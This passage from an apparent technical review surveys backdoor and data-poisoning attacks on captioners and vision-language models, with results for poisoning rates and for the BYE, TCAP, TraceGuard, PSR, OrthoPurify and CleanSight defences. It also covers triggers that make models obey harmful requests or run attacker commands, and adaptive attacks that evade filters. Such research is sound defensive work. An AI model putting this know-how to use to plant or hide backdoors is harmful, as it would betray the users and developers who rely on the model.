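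Some of this has changed since 2023. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, and six now provide cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most popular download program. However, three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Strict checks also discard harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45% of the dataset, had changed since its release, and a strict check would discard them all.

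### One per cent and five per cent of a fine-tuning set

Many current captioners start as a general vision-language model that a developer then fine-tunes, meaning trains further, on a much smaller dataset. *BackdoorVLM*, the November 2025 benchmark, covers this situation by adding either 200 poisoned examples (about 1%) or 1,000 (about 5%) to 20,000 clean ones. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 did what the attacker wanted when the trigger was present.

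| Attacker's aim | Small patch, 1% | Small patch, 5% | Faint picture over the whole image, 1% | Word in the user's prompt, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 0.0% | 99.3% | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Add a fixed sentence | 0.0% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Replace "car" with "banana" | 17.1% | 64.8% | 70.2% | 73.0% |
| Describe the *Mona Lisa* instead | 0.6% | 59.5% | 93.8% | 98.4% |

With the small patch as the trigger, 200 poisoned examples had almost no effect, and 1,000 were enough for the two fixed texts. These numbers don't set a general threshold, because 200 examples were plenty when the trigger was a picture blended over the whole image or a word in the prompt. Results also depend on the model. On Qwen2.5-VL, the blended picture at 1% added the fixed sentence in only 29.9% of tests.

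The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the attacker's aim. With 1,000 examples and the patch, replacing one noun worked less often than producing a fixed text. Shadowcast, the attack that made models call Trump "Biden" after as few as 50 poisoned examples, never made a model call a car a banana in this benchmark with 200 examples. The researchers explain that its designers meant it for swaps between similar things.

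The 5% rate used in captioning studies is therefore realistic for a fine-tuning set in one respect, since it amounts to a few hundred or a thousand examples. But we can't tell from the benchmark whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset made the difference, because the clean part always had 20,000 examples and the two rose together. They also rose together in Fan and colleagues' experiments with different poisoning rates. Separating their effects would require adding the same 300 poisoned images to clean captioning datasets of very different sizes.

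### Number or share: evidence from text models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked about equally well when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

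A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a dataset has $N$ examples, $k$ of them poisoned, and training makes $E$ passes through it in batches of $B$. There are $EN/B$ training steps, and on average the poisoned examples contribute a share $k/N$ of each step. Their total contribution is

$$\frac{EN}{B}\times\frac{k}{N}=\frac{Ek}{B}$$

A fixed number of poisoned examples has about the same total effect whatever the size of the dataset, because a larger dataset makes the poison weaker at each step but adds more steps. This assumes that the clean examples don't undo what the poisoned ones teach, which is only roughly true. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they should do little to remove the backdoor, but it slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training some poisoned models on clean text alone.

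The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the amount of clean data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, argued that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker controls a percentage of the data, because for large models this would require volumes of poisoned data that would probably never exist.

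*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is less encouraging for attackers who have only a few hundred documents. The researchers tried to make a model that runs commands on a computer execute the attacker's command whenever it met a trigger, even after several later rounds of clean training. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, at least one of 32 attempts produced the command on 13.1% of prompts with the smallest model, 51.9% with the middle one and 92.7% with the largest, which had 4 billion parameters.

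Success was much lower when the trigger was a rare string of characters, and it fell sharply with less poison. In single runs of the largest model, the success rate was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest poisoning rate corresponds to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model output gibberish, yet the backdoor hardly ever worked. The number of examples an attacker needs clearly depends on what the model has to learn and on how much clean training follows, though it may barely depend on the size of the dataset.

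These models are not captioners, and neither study used images. The findings may not apply to captioning, because in *BackdoorVLM* 200 examples were enough for a trigger word but not for a patch. The closest evidence from image-text models is also ambiguous. In Carlini and Terzis's targeted attacks, 3 poisoned pairs in 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 in another dataset of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, the attack with 15 should have succeeded more often. The gap could be due to chance, since each rate probably comes from 32 models, or to the different kinds of captions in the two datasets.

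### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues showed that extra clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, whereas all of the above assumes that it either dilutes the poison or makes no difference. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Extra training steps don't explain this, since training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long still produced no German.

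They explain the effect with a small regression model. The poisoned examples have two features that always occur together: the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name). Training can attribute the German to either one. It prefers the task, because the task makes up most of the prompt and a small adjustment to it is enough. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model answers it in English. The clean examples contain the task without any trace of German, so the only feature left to explain the German is the name. The model then shows this fraction of the trait when it meets the trigger:

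$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to changing its response to the task and to the trigger, and $c$ is much larger than $a$. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding 100,000 matching clean ones raises $L$ to 25%.

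Because the constants were chosen for illustration, the agreement with the measured 72.0% is not evidence for the formula. The formula's general shape fits the results better than its details do. For a dataset of fixed size with closely matching clean examples, it predicts that the backdoor is strongest when about half the data is poisoned. In the main experiment the peak was at 30%, although its position varied when the experiment was repeated. The formula also can't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes worked without any clean data.

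The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The classifier then identified other digits with the patch as 7s in 9.8% of tests. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 images of other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%. The classifier almost always identified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s, with or without the added clean images. The contrast between patched and clean images was therefore necessary only for the backdoor to spread to digits that the attacker had not poisoned.

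This resembles Fan and colleagues' finding that a captioner learns to caption marked dogs as cats more reliably if the training set also contains the unmarked original of each photograph. The comparison is an inference, because nobody has applied the regression model to captioning. The details of each poisoned photograph would correspond to the task. The unmarked original shares almost all of those details, so its $q$ would be close to 1, while a photograph of a dog in another setting would share fewer and have a lower $q$.

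If the inference is right, a victim who mixes a poisoned set of dog photographs with their own clean ones might strengthen the backdoor. But Clarke and colleagues found that adding more clean data weakened the effect once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The *BackdoorVLM* experiments used batches of 128 and a 5% poisoning rate, so each batch contained about six poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis used batches of 1,024 and a rate of 0.01%, so only about one batch in ten contained any. The strengthening effect is therefore more likely to matter in fine-tuning than in web-scale training.

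Contrasting examples can also weaken a backdoor if they contain part of the trigger. Some *BackdoorVLM* attacks required both a word in the prompt and a patch on the image. In one of them, LLaVA-1.5 replaced the car with a banana in 77.5% of tests with the full trigger, but also in 74.2% with the word alone. Adding training examples that had only the word or only the patch, with true answers, cut the rate for the word alone to 23.2%. But it also cut the rate for the full trigger to 26.8%, so the backdoor usually failed.

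### Web data, shared datasets and finished models

An attacker who poisons web data can reach many models at once but controls a very small share of the data. Attackers can also poison data without buying domains. Graf and others (2026), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that poisoned text can get through realistic web-crawling pipelines. Developers usually train a model further on cleaner data, which may weaken any backdoor it has learned.

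Shared fine-tuning datasets fit the published captioning attacks best. They are small, their users train on both the images and the captions as supplied, and an attacker who publishes the whole dataset can choose any poisoning rate. Poisoning 5% of the 3,500 training pairs that Lin and colleagues used, for example, would require only 175 poisoned pairs. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of web poisoning.

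A poisoned fine-tuning set could also affect later models. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) examines how a backdoor spreads from a teacher model to student models that learn from it. The attacker poisons 5% of the teacher's training images, with Flickr8k as one of the datasets, but also puts triggered images into the students' training data, so the teacher doesn't pass on the backdoor unaided.

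The poisoning rate is irrelevant to someone who downloads a finished model, because the attacker can use as much poison as the attack needs. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes the usual process for language models, in which one party publishes a model in a public registry and another may deploy it without checking its behaviour. Confirming that the file came from the named publisher doesn't reveal what the model will do. An attacker may not even need poisoned data, since *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes inserting a backdoor in a vision-language model by modifying its weights directly. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security article, warns about both poisoned datasets and poisoned models, but for coding agents rather than captioners.

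The attacks on captioners described so far are all experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models. Carlini and colleagues searched two image-text datasets for real poisoning by looking for domains that had changed owners and now supplied different pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. They looked only for this method, and only at copies of LAION-400M from no later than August 2022, so their search cannot show whether fine-tuning sets or models have been poisoned.

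## Filtering poisoned pairs and repairing trained models, 2025–2026

Since 2025, researchers have designed defences that work on vision-language models and don't need class labels. Some remove poisoned pairs from a fine-tuning set, and others repair a trained model.

### Reading the fine-tuned model's attention

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a filter called BYE ("Believe Your Eyes") in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*. They designed it for companies that fine-tune models on data their customers upload. The defender needs the suspect training set and a model to train on it, but no clean examples. BYE relies on a side effect of the backdoor. When a backdoored model starts its answer about a marked image, most of its attention to the image goes to the mark.

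The filter works in five steps:

1. The defender fine-tunes the model on all the data, including any poison.
2. The defender runs this model on every training image and records how the attention of the first output word is spread over the image, separately for each layer.
3. For each layer, the defender calculates the entropy of these attention weights, $H=-\sum_t a_t\log a_t$, which is low when a few places get most of the attention.
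4. The defender fits two bell curves to each layer's entropies and keeps only the layers in which the curves are well separated.
5. The defender averages each image's entropy over those layers, splits the images into two groups, deletes the group with low entropy and trains the model again on the rest.

LLaVA-1.5 represents an image with 576 vectors. If the attention is spread evenly over all of them, the entropy is $\log 576\approx 6.4$. If it is spread over only the four that contain a small patch, the entropy is $\log 4\approx 1.4$. To decide whether a layer separates the images well enough, Rong and colleagues compare the distance between the two means with the spread of the two curves:

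$$\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\ \ge\ 2$$

The training data for captioning consisted of 10,000 images from Flickr30k. Of these, 10% had a black square added at the centre and their captions replaced with "Backdoor Attack!".

| Model | Success, before → after BYE | CIDEr, before → after BYE | Poisoned pairs found | Share of deleted pairs that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
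| LLaVA-1.5 | 82.8% → 1.4% | 71.0 → 70.6 | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| InternVL2.5 | 76.6% → 12.4% | 48.6 → 47.2 | 82.0% | 95.7% |

Deleting a random 20% of the pairs instead left the success rate on LLaVA-1.5 at 81.5%, so the choice of pairs mattered. BYE missed about 197 of the 1,000 poisoned pairs on LLaVA-1.5, but the attack still almost disappeared. This agrees with the *BackdoorVLM* benchmark, in which 200 poisoned examples with a small patch had almost no effect. A filter can miss some of the poison and still stop an attack that needs several hundred examples to work.

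Rong and colleagues report no test on an unpoisoned dataset. Like activation clustering, BYE splits even clean data into two groups, so the only protection for a clean dataset is the rule that a layer must separate the images well.

### Triggers that cover the whole image

BYE assumes that the trigger is in one small area. If the attacker blends a faint picture over the whole photograph, the model's attention has no single place to concentrate, and its entropy may not fall. In *TCAP*, Liu, Fang and Cong (2026) reported a question-answering test on LLaVA-NeXT with such a trigger, in which BYE deleted nearly all the clean examples and kept most of the poisoned ones. Their precision and recall figures imply that about 550 of 6,218 examples remained, almost all of them poisoned. The model trained on these answered no ordinary question correctly and produced the attacker's text for every triggered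 image.

BYE also worked poorly on two of the three newer models tested when the trigger was a plain patch. On Qwen3-VL, it found 99.9% of the poisoned examples, but only 14.5% of the examples it deleted were poisoned, so it threw out about two thirds of the clean data.

Liu and colleagues' own filter, TCAP, also starts by fine-tuning the model on the suspect data and reading the attention of the first output word. It measures how that attention is divided among the image, the user's question and the fixed instructions that surround every prompt, rather than where in the image it goes. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights. In a backdoored model, a few heads in the later layers give the fixed instructions either much less or much more attention than usual when the image contains the trigger.

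TCAP fits a mixture of up to five bell curves to each head's attention to the fixed instructions. From the last eight layers, it selects the ten heads that best separate a small unusual group from the rest. These heads vote on every training example, and a statistical procedure weights the votes by each head's estimated reliability. The defender deletes the examples that are more likely than not to be poisoned, then retrains the model.

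The captioning test used COCO images with new captions, 10% of them poisoned with a blended picture and the same "Backdoor Attack!" text. Each table cell gives the success rate, then the CIDEr score on clean images.

| Model | No filter | BYE | TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 90.2%, 65.4 | 54.1%, 60.9 | 0.2%, 61.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 92.8%, 64.0 | 94.1%, 63.4 | 3.4%, 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 93.5%, 62.6 | 87.4%, 65.1 | 0.0%, 65.9 |

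TCAP does much better here, but its results depend on its settings. With a trigger made of faint waves, its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 89.7% with ten voting heads, 62.1% with eight and 1.4% with six. A defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't tell how many heads to use.

The lowest poisoning rate in these tests was 5%, which leaves a significant gap because a blended-image trigger worked well on LLaVA-1.5 at 1% in *BackdoorVLM*. Missing a few poisoned examples can also matter more with this kind of trigger. In a question-answering test on Qwen3-VL, TCAP missed about 44 of 622 poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 15.6% of the time.

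Both filters check only the first output word. This suits an attack that replaces the whole answer, because the first word is then "Backdoor" instead of an ordinary opening. In the object-name attack of Fan and colleagues, the caption begins with "a" whether the next word is "dog" or "cat", so attention at the first word may not reveal the attack. The mark's position made it hard to pick out in Grad-CAM's heat maps and could also hide it from BYE.

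### Filtering without training the model first

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first round of training. The defender needs the suspect pairs and public image and text encoders, but no clean set or estimate of the poisoning rate. For each pair, the filter finds the most similar photographs and checks whether their captions resemble the pair's caption. It also finds the most similar captions and checks whether their photographs resemble the pair's photograph. The filter also measures how often a phrase recurs across the dataset, and whether deleting a phrase brings the caption closer to those of similar photographs. TraceGuard ranks all pairs by each measure and uses the overlap among the top-ranked pairs to decide how many to delete.

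Across 19 combinations of attack and training task, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. At these rates, it would delete 492 poisoned pairs and 513 clean ones from a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 5% poison. After training on the filtered data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases. The tests included fine-tuning of models that generate text, but the averages don't separate out captioning results. The researchers also found that attackers who adapted to the filter could evade it, and that it needlessly deleted data from clean datasets.

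In principle, this approach suits the object-name attack better than an attention filter does. A marked photograph of a dog captioned "a cat runs across the grass" would have dogs as its image neighbours and cats as its caption neighbours. Deleting "cat" should bring the caption closer to those of the similar photographs. The optimised mark could interfere with this comparison by distorting the image encoder's output. CBV keeps true captions and redraws the objects, so the filter would have fewer mismatches to detect.

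A developer could also keep all the pairs and limit what the model learns from them. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) constrains how fine-tuning changes the adaptor. Its experiments include captioning on COCO and Flickr30k, with seven attacks at a 1% poisoning rate.

### Restoring the most fragile channels

A victim who has only the finished model can try to repair it. In *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from TCAP's, changed the adaptor's weights by small percentages, chosen to harm captions of clean images as much as possible. Changes within the same limit did more damage in backdoored adaptors than in a clean one. Their repair method starts from this effect, which they call projection fragility. They don't establish its cause, but one possibility is that small changes can partly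 activate the backdoor even without a trigger.

Their repair method, Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR), needs the adaptor's original pretrained weights and 256 clean examples of the task. An adaptor layer has many output channels, each of which produces one number from its own row of weights. PSR gives channel $i$ a score $\theta_i$ between 0 and 1, and replaces its output $u_i$ temporarily with

$$\tilde u_i=u_i\,\theta_i\,(1+\delta_i),\qquad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon$$

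PSR then alternates between finding the small disturbances $\delta$ that most raise the loss on the clean examples and adjusting the scores to lower that loss, with a penalty that pushes all scores towards zero. Channels that ordinary captions need keep high scores, because turning them down would make those captions worse, while channels through which small disturbances do a lot of damage get low scores. Finally, PSR discards the disturbances and scores, and resets the lowest-scoring 30% of channels in each layer to their pretrained weights.

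Liu and colleagues tested six attacks on COCO captioning, all with the target text "you have been hacked lol". Three of them, BadNets, TrojVLM and VLOOD, use patches. The other three blend a picture into the image, warp the image slightly (WaNet), or hide a different faint pattern in every image (ISSBA). As a control, they also reset the same number of randomly chosen channels.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5: no defence | Random channels | PSR | Qwen3-VL: no defence | Random channels | PSR |
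|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 99.3% | 53.5% | 0.9% |
| Blended | 95.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 16.4% | 1.7% |
| ISSBA | 97.2% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 91.3% | 38.3% | 0.0% |
| TrojVLM | 93.5% | 3.4% | 1.6% | 97.4% | 67.8% | 0.3% |
| VLOOD | 98.7% | 34.1% | 0.3% | 91.5% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| WaNet | 92.4% | 16.9% | 0.6% | 95.6% | 47.6% | 0.0% |

On LLaVA-1.5, resetting random channels removed most of the backdoor, and for BadNets it worked as well as PSR. Most of the benefit on this model therefore comes from returning part of the adaptor to its old values, regardless of which part. On Qwen3-VL, whose adaptor is spread over several modules, the choice of channels made a large difference. PSR had little effect on caption quality in either model. The largest fall in CIDEr was from 127.7 to 123.0, for the blended trigger on Qwen3-VL, and in some cases the score rose.

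Resetting every channel would remove any backdoor that fine-tuning put in the adaptor, but it would also undo the fine-tuning. On Qwen3-VL, this full reset lowered CIDEr to 68.8. Zeroing the channels PSR selected, instead of restoring their old values, also stopped the attacks but left CIDEr between 97.4 and 118.3.

Attacks designed with knowledge of the repair method did not defeat it. In the strongest test, Liu and colleagues simulated the whole repair during the attack's training to try to make the backdoor survive it. After the real repair, the attack's success rate was at most 2.9%.

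### Removing hijacked directions

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* presents OrthoPurify, which also compares the suspect adaptor with its pretrained version. It needs only 64 clean examples. It removes part of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, $\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{pretrained}}$, instead of resetting channels.

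A direction here is a particular combination of the layer's inputs. Take a tiny layer with three inputs and two outputs, and suppose that the first two inputs describe the photograph while the third is zero unless the trigger is present. Fine-tuning on clean data and on poisoned data might change the weights by

$$\Delta W_{\text{clean}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{suspect}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

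The clean change responds to the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the suspect change to $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. They share the first direction, so the angle between them there is 0°. The suspect change's other direction is at 90° to everything in the clean change. It is a hijacked direction, because training has used it for the trigger instead of for describing photographs. If $d$ is that direction, written as a column, the repair is

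$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W_{\text{suspect}}\,d\,d^{\top}$$

In the example, this deletes the 1 in the bottom row. For a triggered photograph with inputs $(1,1,3)$, the suspect change added $(2,3)$ to the layer's output before the repair and adds $(2,0)$ after it. It also adds $(2,0)$ for the same photograph without the trigger, whose inputs are $(1,1,0)$. Clean training would have led to $(2,1)$, because the model would have learned something in the second direction that the repair doesn't supply.

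In a real adaptor, each direction mixes thousands of inputs, and nobody knows which directions respond to a trigger. OrthoPurify uses singular value decomposition to find the ten directions to which a matrix responds most strongly. The defender also lacks the clean change, so the method approximates it by training the pretrained adaptor on the 64 clean examples for eight steps. This is enough because the main directions settle almost immediately. OrthoPurify then removes any direction more than 50° from the clean ones. In the researchers' analysis, ordinary directions were within 30° of the clean ones and hijacked directions were more than 70° away.

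Before the repair, the same six types of attack succeeded in 81.6% to 100% of tests on COCO. After it, none succeeded on any of the 512 test images for either model. The table shows CIDEr scores on clean images.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5, before → after | Qwen3-VL, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 121.5 → 125.9 | 70.9 → 71.6 |
| Blended | 130.0 → 131.8 | 67.9 → 70.0 |
| WaNet | 121.5 → 126.2 | 68.0 → 69.8 |
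| ISSBA | 126.7 → 125.1 | 66.0 → 64.9 |
| TrojVLM | 107.7 → 130.1 | 79.2 → 74.1 |
| VLOOD | 117.4 → 121.8 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

The Qwen3-VL scores are a weak test of whether the repair preserves what the model learned in fine-tuning. Except for VLOOD's, they are close to 68.8, the score of Qwen3-VL with its pretrained adaptor in the PSR experiments, which used the same dataset and prompt. If these scores are comparable, fine-tuning had done little to improve this model's captions, and a defender could have gone back to the pretrained adaptor with almost no loss in caption quality. The LLaVA results have no obvious problem of this kind.

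Both sets of experiments also omit a comparison between repairing the suspect adaptor and replacing it. A defender with the pretrained adaptor and some clean examples could train a new adaptor on those examples. OrthoPurify trains such an adaptor as a reference, but the researchers don't report how well it writes captions, so we can't tell how much a defender gains by repairing the suspect one.

A control experiment supports the method's choice of directions. For BadNets on LLaVA-1.5, the method removed three of the top ten directions, and the attack stopped working. Removing three of the ten at random left an average attack success rate of 70.7%, and removing the three closest to the clean directions left 83.8%. However, the attack rarely worked when the researchers kept only the hijacked directions and dropped the rest of the change, so the backdoor isn't wholly contained in those directions.

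OrthoPurify also found directions to remove in models fine-tuned on clean data, so a large angle doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Removing these directions raised the clean LLaVA model's CIDEr on COCO from 125.2 to 133.1, so the gains in the table may not come from undoing the attack's damage. In question answering, the same treatment lowered the clean model's accuracy from 71.0 to 66.9. A cautious user could apply the repair to any downloaded captioner without knowing whether it had been backdoored.

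OrthoPurify was less robust than PSR to attackers who knew about it. When the researchers penalised weight changes outside the directions that clean training would use, the backdoor in LLaVA-1.5 still worked 91% to 96% of the time after the standard repair. Lowering the threshold from 50° to 20° reduced this rate to zero. The researchers recommend lowering it while monitoring caption quality on clean images, but a defender can't tell from the attack itself that the standard setting has failed.

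### When the pretrained weights are already poisoned

PSR and OrthoPurify both trust the pretrained weights. If those weights already contain a backdoor, PSR may copy parts of it back into the model. OrthoPurify would leave it in place, as its formula shows when $D$ contains all the hijacked directions as columns:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{pretrained}}+\Delta W_{\text{suspect}}\,(I-DD^{\top})$$

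The repair changes only the second term, so anything in the first term remains. Neither team tested this case. Filtering the fine-tuning data wouldn't help either, because that data might contain no poison.

The outcome is better if only the suspect copy is poisoned and the defender has a clean original. In one test, an attack had backdoored the image encoder but not the adaptor. Applying OrthoPurify to the encoder lowered the attack's success rate from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with 2.7% of clean images that also counted as successes. OrthoPurify also removed fixed-phrase backdoors from models in which the attacker had trained every part. The PSR experiments covered only backdoors in the adaptor.

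Repairing the adaptor may also miss a backdoor in the language model. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a specially altered image can activate a backdoor that an attacker planted with a text trigger, even though nobody had poisoned the vision side.

### Checking whether a model has a backdoor

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, test the text encoders of models like CLIP for backdoors, which a buyer might prefer to do before deciding whether to repair a model. They found that a trigger word makes the encoder's vectors for all the words in a sentence unusually similar. Their detector searches for an artificial word vector that has this effect, then checks whether it behaves like a planted backdoor or like the similar quirks they found in OpenAI's original CLIP. On 3,600 models, its F1 score was 89.9%.

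This detector checks a text encoder for fixed text triggers, so it doesn't apply to the captioning attacks described here, which put their triggers in the image. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier detector for image encoders, but it would miss an attack that trains only the adaptor, because that leaves the image encoder unchanged.

### Attacks with changing captions

BYE, TCAP, PSR and OrthoPurify were all tested on captioning backdoors that planted a fixed phrase. The closest any of them came to varied output was a test in which OrthoPurify removed a backdoor with three possible target texts, which the attacker had assigned at random, regardless of what the photographs showed. None of the four was tested on the object-name attack, Phantasia's slogans, CBV or the programmable backdoor of Lin and colleagues.

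A defense that works against fixed phrases may not work against attacks that swap one object for another. The adaptor can produce "you have been hacked lol" from the trigger alone, and a separate shortcut like this should stand out at a large angle to the directions that ordinary captioning uses. To change "dog" to "cat" in a caption but keep the wet grass, the model must still use most of the same image features, so the change might lie closer to those directions. The change might also be outside the adaptor, since Yuan and colleagues' swap of dogs for cats mostly failed when they froze the image encoder.

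The two repair methods have a more basic limitation for the older captioners that Fan and colleagues attacked. The victim trains the LSTM decoder on the captioning data from random starting values, so there is no pretrained decoder to restore or compare with. But the victim has the training pairs and can search them for near-duplicates.

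## Checking and cleaning images when the captioner is in use, 2025–2026

A user who can't retrain a captioner or repair its weights can still check or alter each image before captioning. Altering the pixels can be used with any captioner, including one that runs on a company's servers. Newer defences use the captioner's attention weights, so they need access to its internal calculations. Nearly all the tests used backdoors that insert a fixed phrase into the caption.

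### Blurring, rotating and redrawing the image

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If the trigger is fine random noise, much of it cancels out, because averaging nine independent values reduces their typical size to a third. JPEG compression can also weaken such a trigger by discarding much of the finest detail, and adding noise can mask a faint pattern. A solid black square is harder to remove because it is still a dark patch after mild blurring, and the captioner may still respond to it.

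These changes also destroy detail that the captioner needs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, measured both effects on LLaVA-1.5. They planted each backdoor by training the adaptor on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate on COCO, followed by the CIDEr score on clean images.

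| Change to the image | BadNets (patch) | WaNet (warping) | TrojVLM | VLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2%, 135.7 | 98.8%, 126.9 | 100%, 126.0 | 100%, 104.1 |
| Blur | 84.8%, 140.9 | 99.2%, 121.7 | 98.8%, 129.9 | 99.6%, 99.4 |
| Mirror, shrink and rotate | 31.3%, 130.6 | 59.4%, 115.9 | 94.1%, 101.7 | 96.9%, 72.8 |
| Rebuild suspicious areas (BDMAE) | 27.0%, 128.8 | 98.8%, 58.0 | 77.7%, 112.8 | 85.2%, 85.6 |
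| Add noise, then remove it (SampDetox) | 40.6%, 138.5 | 87.5%, 119.0 | 96.1%, 133.2 | 94.5%, 98.3 |
| Blur, then restore detail (ZIP) | 34.3%, 125.8 | 5.9%, 119.6 | 89.8%, 123.5 | 89.5%, 101.4 |

SampDetox and ZIP both use a diffusion model to restore the image. ZIP nearly stopped the warping attack, but no method brought TrojVLM's success rate below 77%. Most of the success rates match whole numbers out of 256 test images, so chance could explain small differences in CIDEr, such as the apparent gain from blurring with BadNets. Chance is less likely to explain larger losses, such as the 30% drop in the VLOOD captioner's score after mirroring, shrinking and rotating the images.

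Altering clean images can also activate the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues investigated why caption quality on Flickr8k fell from 131.5 to 72.4 with the ISSBA attack. They found that the captioner often produced the target text for altered images that had no trigger.

CIDEr can miss some of the damage. Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right and reverses any writing in it, which may change only one or two words of the caption. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much such defences reduce caption quality with a different score, SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two captions.

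### CleanSight: comparing attention to the image and the prompt

Zhang and colleagues found that LLaVA's backdoors depended much more on attention than on exact pixels. When they made the model spread its attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working even though the trigger was still in the image. They also found that in the model's middle layers, image tokens, the vectors that represent parts of the image, normally get much less attention than the text, but a trigger reversed this.

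Their defence, CleanSight, uses this reversal to detect triggered images. It needs a small set of clean images, 200 in the main experiments, and works as follows:

1. In three middle layers, CleanSight calculates how much attention each attention head gives to the image and to the user's prompt as the model produces a word. It divides the first amount by the second.
2. It compares these ratios with their averages for the clean images and combines the differences into one distance.
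3. If the distance is greater than for 99% of the clean images, it flags the new image.
4. In a flagged image, it finds every image token that gets more than a set amount of attention from any head. The model then ignores these tokens in all later layers and for all later words.

If $\alpha_j^{\ell,h}$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $j$, the ratio is

$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{image}}\alpha_j^{\ell,h}}{\sum_{j\in\text{prompt}}\alpha_j^{\ell,h}}$$

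The distance treats each ratio as a separate dimension, measured in standard deviations. With $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ as the mean and standard deviation of ratio $s_k$ over the clean images,

$$d=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\frac{s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers for a model with only two heads. The remaining attention goes to the fixed instructions, which the ratio leaves out.

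| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images: average ratio | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Clean images: standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New image: attention to image | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| New image: attention to prompt | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| New image: ratio | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviations above average | 4 | 3 |

The distance is $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$. If 99% of clean images have a distance below 3, CleanSight flags this image. An ordinary photograph with ratios of 0.6 and 0.8 has a distance of 1 and passes.

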